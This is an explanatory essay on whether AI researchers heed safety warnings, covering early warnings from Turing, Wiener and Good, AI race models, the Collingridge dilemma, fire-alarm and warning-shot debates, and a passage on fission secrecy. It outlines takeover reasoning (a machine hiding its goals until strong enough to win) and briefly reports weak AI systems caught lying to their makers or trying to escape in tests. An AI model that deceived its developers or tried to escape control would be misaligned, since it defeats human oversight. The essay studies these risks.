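# Can the AI research community still change course, and do researchers heed safety warnings?

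## What "too late" and "heeding a warning" mean

Since the early 1950s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have warned that humans could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) if it became capable enough. The worry is that people will build machines that outthink them, fail to give those machines the goals they intended, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. For decades the warnings came from a few people, and most AI researchers paid them little attention. Today some of the most prominent warnings come from the companies that build the most capable systems, and from those companies' staff, who published a joint statement in 2026.

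People often talk past each other about whether AI researchers heed safety warnings and whether it is too late for them to change course, because "researchers", "heed" and "too late" can each mean several things.

### Who the researchers are

University researchers and their students choose their topics more freely than anyone else in the field, but very few can pay for the computing that the most capable models need. Those models come from frontier labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers and engineers who build the models there can refuse a task, petition their managers, resign or talk to the press, but they don't usually decide whether the company trains its next model. The lab's leaders decide that, and they answer to boards, investors and governments. A professor who becomes convinced of the danger can change what one university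 group does, but a chief executive who becomes convinced could, in principle, halt a training run the same day.

Researchers also differ in whether they work on capabilities or safety. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to keep them from causing serious harm, and it includes alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. The two overlap, since a technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

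### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Training starts with pretraining, in which the company runs a vast collection of text and other data through the network. The network predicts the next fragment of each passage, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

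Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, for example by whether code passes its tests or whether a rater prefers an answer, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of a model's skill at long tasks and much of its alignment come from this stage. The company then tests the model, usually uses it internally, and may release it.

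A company can therefore pause at several stages, with different effects. It can delay pretraining, stop reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, or finish the model and keep it in-house. In the last case, its staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor.

That matters a good deal in December 2026. Frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring the models are still imperfect.

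### Belief, choice of work and restraint

A researcher can heed a warning by coming to believe that the danger is real and likely enough to matter, by taking up safety research, or by restraint, which means delaying, limiting or giving up work that they could do. Groups can practise restraint too. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, usually for a limited time. Since 2026, people have used "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

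None of these guarantees the others. Someone can think AI might kill everyone and still work to speed it up, perhaps because they expect a less careful rival to get there first otherwise. A company can hire a hundred safety researchers and speed up its capabilities research in the same quarter. Each also requires different evidence. Surveys can measure belief, and counts of papers, staff and money can measure choice of work. Restraint shows up only in conduct and is hard to observe, because an experiment that nobody ran leaves few traces.

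### Senses of "too late"

"Too late" can mean that safety work needs more time than remains. Suppose researchers need *S* more years to learn how to keep very capable AI under control, and such AI is *C* years away. It is too late in this sense when *S* is greater than *C*. Nobody knows either number, but estimates of *C* have fallen a long way. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that forecasters in 2020 and 2021 still tended to expect the critical breakthrough to be decades away, and that by 2024 many of them spoke of single-digit years. Restraint would raise *C*, and more safety research might lower *S*, so whether it is too late in this sense depends partly on what people choose to do.

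People also use "too late" to mean that researchers no longer make the decisions. Executives, investors and governments may have taken them over, or AI systems may be doing so much of the research that it no longer matters much what human researchers are willing to work on. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A simple test is whether much would happen differently if every researcher changed their mind tomorrow. If not, persuading researchers is wasted effort, however many years are left.

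The last meaning is that no group can slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on and take its place. "Late" is a slightly odd word for this, since rivalry could have had the same effect at any date. Unlike the loss of influence, this obstacle would go away if all the groups were willing to slow down together. Someone who says "it's too late" may mean any of these, and each has a different remedy: gaining time, persuading somebody else, or negotiating an agreement.

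### Turing, Wiener, Good and their critics

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the basic theory of the computer, was among the first to warn about thinking machines. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing said people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he expected that the species would still feel humbled. The same year, he gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. He wanted people to accept that machines might outthink them, but he proposed no change in what anyone should build.

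Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people "pooh-poohed" the danger because they believed a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. His main argument was about speed. People can in principle understand any machine they build, but they may understand it only long after it has acted, so they may not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that our understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance, which is close to what people now call pacing. He also concluded that anyone who starts a process too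 fast to interrupt should first check that the goal they gave the machine is "the purpose which we really desire", a fair statement of the alignment problem. Wiener called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied within months. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in the journal *Science*, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down. He kept to this view, and in later comments on an early Wiener paper, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he regretted Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". He did admit one exception, according to Burck (1964) in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit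 man?*, which was that someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's frontier models are neural networks, though hardly copies of a brain, so it is hard to say whether he was wrong about this. His more general claim, that a machine can do only what someone has shown it how to do, has held up badly.

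Burck also reported a warning by two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that people would hand important decisions to computers. He called their case one-sided and built on supposition, but added that "only fools will not be given pause by them". He then argued that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people were unlikely to overlook them. This argument is weak, because plenty of warnings go unheeded, but people still make a version of it when they cite a lab's public concern as a reason to trust the lab.

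I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the idea its best-known form. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though people read the proviso about control as a call for caution.

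Good later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a 1998 biographical note he found among Good's papers. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He now thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over. This is the claim that no group can slow down alone, made 25 years before the open letters of 2023.

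### From *Superintelligence* to Asilomar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström, a mathematician who agrees with its conclusions, lays out the argument in two premises. The first is that people could, in the not too distant future, build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power. The second is that unless its builders take great care, the machine may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare. The second premise rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying switched on and acquiring resources help with nearly every goal, so a machine would have reason to do both whatever its final goal. It would also have reason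 to hide this until it was strong enough to win. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse knowing facts with sharing values, though he grants that nobody has proved the theses as one proves a theorem.

In January 2015 the argument reached the people who could act on it. The programme of the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of DeepMind among the organisers, and a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" at which Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke. The meeting produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Thousands of people signed it, including the leading figures in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua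 Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

They signed a request for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Signing it didn't commit anyone to building less, which probably explains why people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. The request had some success in changing what some people worked on. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. But Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who were both in Puerto Rico, took the warning seriously and responded by helping to found another lab, OpenAI, before the end of the year, rather than holding back.

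Others thought the whole subject premature. Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in February 2015 that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He gave an argument for this in the interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, though the remark became famous as a sneer. Ng said that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse, so human-level AI would need very different algorithms. It might be hundreds of years off, and he did not know how anyone could work on the problem productively so far in advance. He worried more about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated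 both the Mars line and this worry a year later. Ng allowed that the danger might come one day and rejected only the call to work on it now. The evidence about translation in 2015 made doubt reasonable, but his figure of hundreds of years was a guess, and in 2026 it looks far too long.

The strongest language before 2022 came from a second conference, held at Asilomar in California in 2017. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers, and more people from outside the field, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), agreeing that teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards" and that systems able to improve themselves recursively must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". This was at last a promise about conduct, but the principles named no measures, set no threshold for applying them, and gave nobody the job of checking. A lab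 could sign without changing anything, and an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken its promise.

### When ignoring a warning is right

Heeding a warning is good only if the danger is real and the response reduces it without doing more harm than good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines would set off an explosive advance in science in about 1978. A researcher who believed him and gave up programming out of fear in 1962 would have sacrificed a career's worth of useful work to avert something that was not about to happen. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. After a few forecasts like these, it is reasonable to give the next one less weight.

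Missed dates don't show that the danger is imaginary. Wiener's argument never depended on a date, and the machines he worried about most did not yet exist, so decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence against his argument. How much proof a warning needs depends on the action proposed. Some extra research, like that requested in 2015, costs little enough that a modest chance of serious harm justifies it, but halting a technology that may cure diseases needs a much stronger case.

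To criticize researchers for ignoring a warning, a critic has to show that they had good reason at the time to believe it and that doing as it asked would have helped. The same applies to warnings from the frontier labs, but an executive who calls the company's product dangerously powerful is also, in a way, advertising it. Some researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, suspect that the talk of catastrophe serves to distract from those harms. A motive like that is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, but it doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

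## Theory: why timing and competition can defeat a warning

A warning can fail even if it is true and researchers believe it. It may come before anyone knows enough to act on it, or after the technology has become too useful to give up. The people who believe it may fear losing to rivals if they slow down, or they may all be waiting for somebody else to look worried first. Theorists have studied each of these obstacles and disagree on some points.

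### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about the harms, but change is hard because so many other things depend on the car.

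Society has managed to control some technologies, so the dilemma does not always hold. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of cases and finds several kinds in which control worked. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to limit. Nuclear power and aviation are too complex for anyone to calculate every way they might fail, but competent organisations run them, and nearly everyone accepts the need for caution, so engineers build in several layers of backup. Control has been harder where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the damage that refrigerant gases do to the ozone layer, or where the harm depends on how people use the technology. It has also been hard where one name covers many different activities, and the article gives AI as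 an example.

Frontier AI has features from both lists. A handful of companies train the models in large data centres, which should be about as easy to find and inspect as reactors. But the mechanism of harm is new and disputed, and private companies pay for the research. According to the article, public agencies could halt risky virus experiments partly because they controlled the funding, and no funding agency has that control over a frontier lab.

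AI also doesn't fit the first half of the dilemma well, because Wiener and Good foresaw the danger long before the machines existed. But they could not supply enough detail to justify the burden of control, or to show a regulator in 1965 what to forbid. Croy's main objection to Collingridge, which applies here, is that prediction comes in degrees, and that many technologies have a middle period when people can foresee some harms fairly reliably and can still do something about them. If so, it is too late only once that period is over, and the dilemma alone doesn't show when that is.

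According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to reverse and did not think better forecasting was the solution. He thought people should choose technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix, and should prefer many small installations to a few huge ones. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct, and a frontier data centre has all four. He also named competition as an obstacle, because rivals tend to perfect the established design instead of exploring others.

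Croy replies that reversibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict harms at all can't know how much to spend on it. The difficulty is worse with AI, because learning from mistakes works only if people can still correct them, and the warnings are about machines that would resist correction.

### Which work pays early and which pays late

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered what someone should do first to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, if they expect to have decades. His paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Early work may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of the right one, or it may duplicate what others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done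 in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they are done. Finding out that a whole movement is heading the wrong way saves more effort at the start. Skills last, so it is better to acquire them early. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord guessed that one early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also lists serial depth, which means that some research has to proceed in stages, each depending on the last, so extra people can't make up for a late start.

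Ord's resulting advice depended on when human-level AI was expected. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate of the year by which there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, so he recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, with more technical research in the decades after. He made exceptions for early research that would test whether the danger was credible or make the subject respectable.

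A nearer date changes the advice a lot. A movement that grows by 17% a year turns one unit of early effort into about 110 over thirty years, but into only 1.6 over three. Nearsightedness also matters less, since researchers can now experiment on the kind of model they are worried about, which nobody had built in 2014. With the shorter forecasts of 2026, Ord's reasoning therefore favours direct technical work now. His original advice was reasonable given the survey, but anyone who followed it and planned to delay technical research until the 2030s may have waited too long.

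Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, is the part of the argument most relevant to whether safety work needs more time than remains. If learning to control very capable AI takes ten steps, and each needs the results of the one before, doubling the number of researchers barely shortens the work. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

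In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence can't show precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for that uncertainty collectively, with a portfolio of work suited to different timelines. On this view, training new researchers still makes sense in case the transformation takes longer than forecast.

### A race in which both sides know the odds

Unlike Ord's planner, a frontier lab has several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivalry affects safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds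 the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity could be high without any hatred, simply because a company loses money by coming second.

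When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, with safety level *s*, is ahead by *Δ*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it does, its AI succeeds with probability *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when *s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is *Δ*/*e*. If *Δ*/*e* is above 1, the leader takes full precautions.

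Suppose the lead is 0.2, which is a fifth of the speed a team gives up to be completely safe, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, against 0.3 for coming second, so it would overtake and the world would be no safer. With enmity at 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Both teams know the exact odds and would prefer a safe outcome, yet at the higher enmity the leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

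Extra teams make this worse because the second-best team is usually closer to the best. The average gap between them is *µ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* equals *e*, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give full precautions and no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows neither capability gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

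These results have exceptions. When enmity and *µ* are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The results depend on several assumptions. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, whereas some real safety work also makes the product better. The winner takes everything and the race ends. Teams choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. They also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could get teams out of the trap of trading safety for speed.

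### Races that go on for years

The results change considerably when the players can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

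The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that the leading firm pauses at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A warning could matter a lot at these levels, even if it contained no new information about the danger, as long as it led each firm to expect restraint from the other.

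Firms would still tolerate an uncomfortably high risk, though. Suppose the hazard is constant and two firms start level with the safety threshold. They do better by pacing together than by racing together only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*) times the rate at which their profits would grow in a race, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, both would rather race unless the risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year, even if they trust each other completely. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

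The model also reverses the 2013 result about information. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking a mutual slowdown becomes more tempting. In the earlier model, a team could use knowledge about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms keep watching each other, they can use that knowledge to respond to a breach, which makes a promise to slow down more believable. Real labs compete over many generations of AI models, so the newer result probably applies better to them.

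Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing goes into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears.

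Openness would help in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This doesn't contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are without gaining any of that strength. Gan adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

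The figures are less like forecasts than they seem. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the labs' eagerness to win at the level that makes them choose that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of eagerness would lead them to choose it. The large benefit of delay also depends partly on assuming that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of a full-speed race, which gives earlier safety research time to reduce it.

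How much the loser loses also matters in a race between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, so *W* has the same role as enmity. Racing lowers the country's safety level from 1 to 0.85. If *W* is close to zero, a country that races gives up safety for almost nothing, so self-interest favours a moratorium, but the temptation to race grows as *W* rises. On this account, persuading a government that coming second would be tolerable could do as much to discourage racing as persuading it that AI is dangerous.

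In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, without knowing when the race would end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, gives the payoffs. A safe player earned 1.0 per round against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. But each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would lose everything at the end.

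Participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The experimenters also predicted that behaviour would differ between levels of risk, but the data did not support this. If this holds more widely, warnings may have little effect, because they are supposed to work by telling people that the risk is higher than they thought. But failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, and in this game only the participant who took the risk could be ruined by it.

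### What the models leave out

In all of these models, a lab is a single player with a fixed aim. None of them includes engineers who refuse a task, a board that dismisses the chief executive or a government that forbids the work. Because the models contain no researchers, they can't be used to judge whether researchers still have any influence over what labs do.

The race models also assume that the players agree about the danger, but warnings are meant to change what they believe about it. Suppose that in the worked example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower dismisses the warnings and thinks its AI will be safe whatever it does. It will drop every precaution to win. Although the leader believes the warnings, it can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Convincing one lab may therefore achieve little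 while another remains unconvinced.

No one has measured enmity, the hazard per month, or how much a unit of safety reduces speed. A model can show that sensible people could race into disaster, and which changes would make that more or less likely under its assumptions, but not how likely disaster is. The 60% in the example isn't a real-world estimate.

### Smoke without an alarm

People can also fail to act on a danger that many of them privately suspect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has persistently warned about AI, made this case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay about AI that can do the full range of what people can, known as AGI. He based his argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

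In an experiment described in an online textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants sat in a small room filling in a questionnaire as smoke came through a wall vent and gradually filled it. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If ordinary participants in groups of three had each behaved as people do alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98% of groups. Only three of the eight groups did, though eight is a small sample, and the other five did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. In another version, two of the three people were actors who, according to a textbook from Macmillan, looked up briefly and went back to their forms. Only 10% of the real participants in that version reported the smoke.

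Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. He points out that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argued that AI would never have an equivalent, because any sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.

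Yudkowsky also argued that experts often can't foresee a breakthrough even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60%, and within months it had risen to about 70%.

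Yudkowsky picked these stories because they suit his case, and he grants that people were also saying "fifty years" when it was true. The stories give good reason to distrust an expert's feeling that something is far away, but they can't show that it is close.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that alarms work the way Yudkowsky says. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a participant sitting among actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She also discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. Her evidence is mostly videos, tweets and second-hand accounts, so it shows that people sometimes ignore alarms but not how often. She thinks people usually come to accept a danger gradually, as evidence builds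 up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people risk embarrassment and make it easier for others to do the same.

Grace also notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation from Yudkowsky's, in which people see that others are calm and conclude that the smoke is harmless. The two explanations suggest different ways to get researchers to heed a warning. If embarrassment holds researchers back, it has to become acceptable for them to say what they already think. If they are misreading each other's calm, they need to learn that their colleagues are worried. A public letter with many signatures would help with both.

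Events since then have mostly supported Grace's view. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies had spoken in favour of slowing down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to do so. They did this without an event that everyone accepted as proof. But Yudkowsky allowed that the subject might become respectable very shortly before the end, so a pessimist can read the same facts as support for him.

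### Whether warning shots would work

Many people hope that a warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe, will change minds. There is some reason to expect one. Thinking of a plan to seize power is much easier than carrying it out, so a badly designed AI might try and fail before a competent one succeeds.

Shocks do sometimes prompt institutions to act. The 2026 essay *Warning Shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. America's National Science Foundation had received $3.5 million for its first full year, about a tenth of what its chief advocate had proposed. By 1959 its budget was three times its pre-Sputnik level. The essay also credits the Chernobyl accident with much better nuclear safety. But Sputnik also set off a race, as the essay notes, and a frightening demonstration of AI by a rival country could easily do the same.

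Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI labs might reply that the world needs better AI to defend itself. They point out that nobody could rule out a laboratory origin for COVID, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous went on largely as before.

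*The Lemoine Effect* argues that people get used to incidents. It names the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that one of the company's AI models was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. The same alarm is then hard to raise again, even once the technology has improved enough to justify it. People used to say that an AI caught lying to its makers or trying to escape would shock the world. When this happened in weak systems and contrived tests, most people were not alarmed, though staff and companies did respond to some incidents in 2026.

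*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, from 2026, lists eight conditions for an incident to work as a warning. The incident has to be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it, the blame has to turn them against further development, and somebody has to have a workable policy ready. People probably wouldn't blame AI for a pandemic made with its help, since investigators still disagree about where COVID came from. A cyberattack could be vivid enough. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused panic buying of fuel across the south-eastern United States without reaching the pipeline's control systems. But people would most likely respond to an AI cyberattack by buying more AI for defence.

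Eight conditions make success look very unlikely, but an incident may not have to meet them all. People had warned of reactor accidents for years before Chernobyl, so it arguably wasn't unexpected, and it changed nuclear safety anyway. The essay was written by people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, already favour a halt and don't want anyone to wait for a disaster first. Their argument may still be right, but it is worth checking against cases they didn't choose.

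Grace expects concern to build as incidents accumulate, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to grow tired of them. Both could be right about different people. Someone who sees each incident as a separate news story may stop noticing them, while someone whose job is to record them may grow more worried with each one. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban, and they cite the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an occasion. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the response to an AI incident will depend largely on who has a plan ready when it happens.

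## Historical cases: how other sciences answered warnings from their own members

Scientists have warned their colleagues about nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, bird flu, the editing of human embryos and, most recently, mirror life. When asked to stop, some colleagues refused, some paused their work for a few months, and a few gave it up for good.

### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. If a neutron hit an atomic nucleus and knocked out two more neutrons, those could hit two more nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction. Szilard patented the idea in 1934. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that a year later he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many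 people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In December 1938, scientists discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and prepare for it.

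In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and mentioned that a cable might follow. When none came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard kept trying. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept the majority view among his colleagues, and the main American physics journal held back their papers. At the end of March a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

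Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish. He believed in open science on principle and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power, and manuscripts passing between four countries would probably leak anyway. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that a group in Washington had already announced the French result.

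His next paper, in April 1939, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success", and that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

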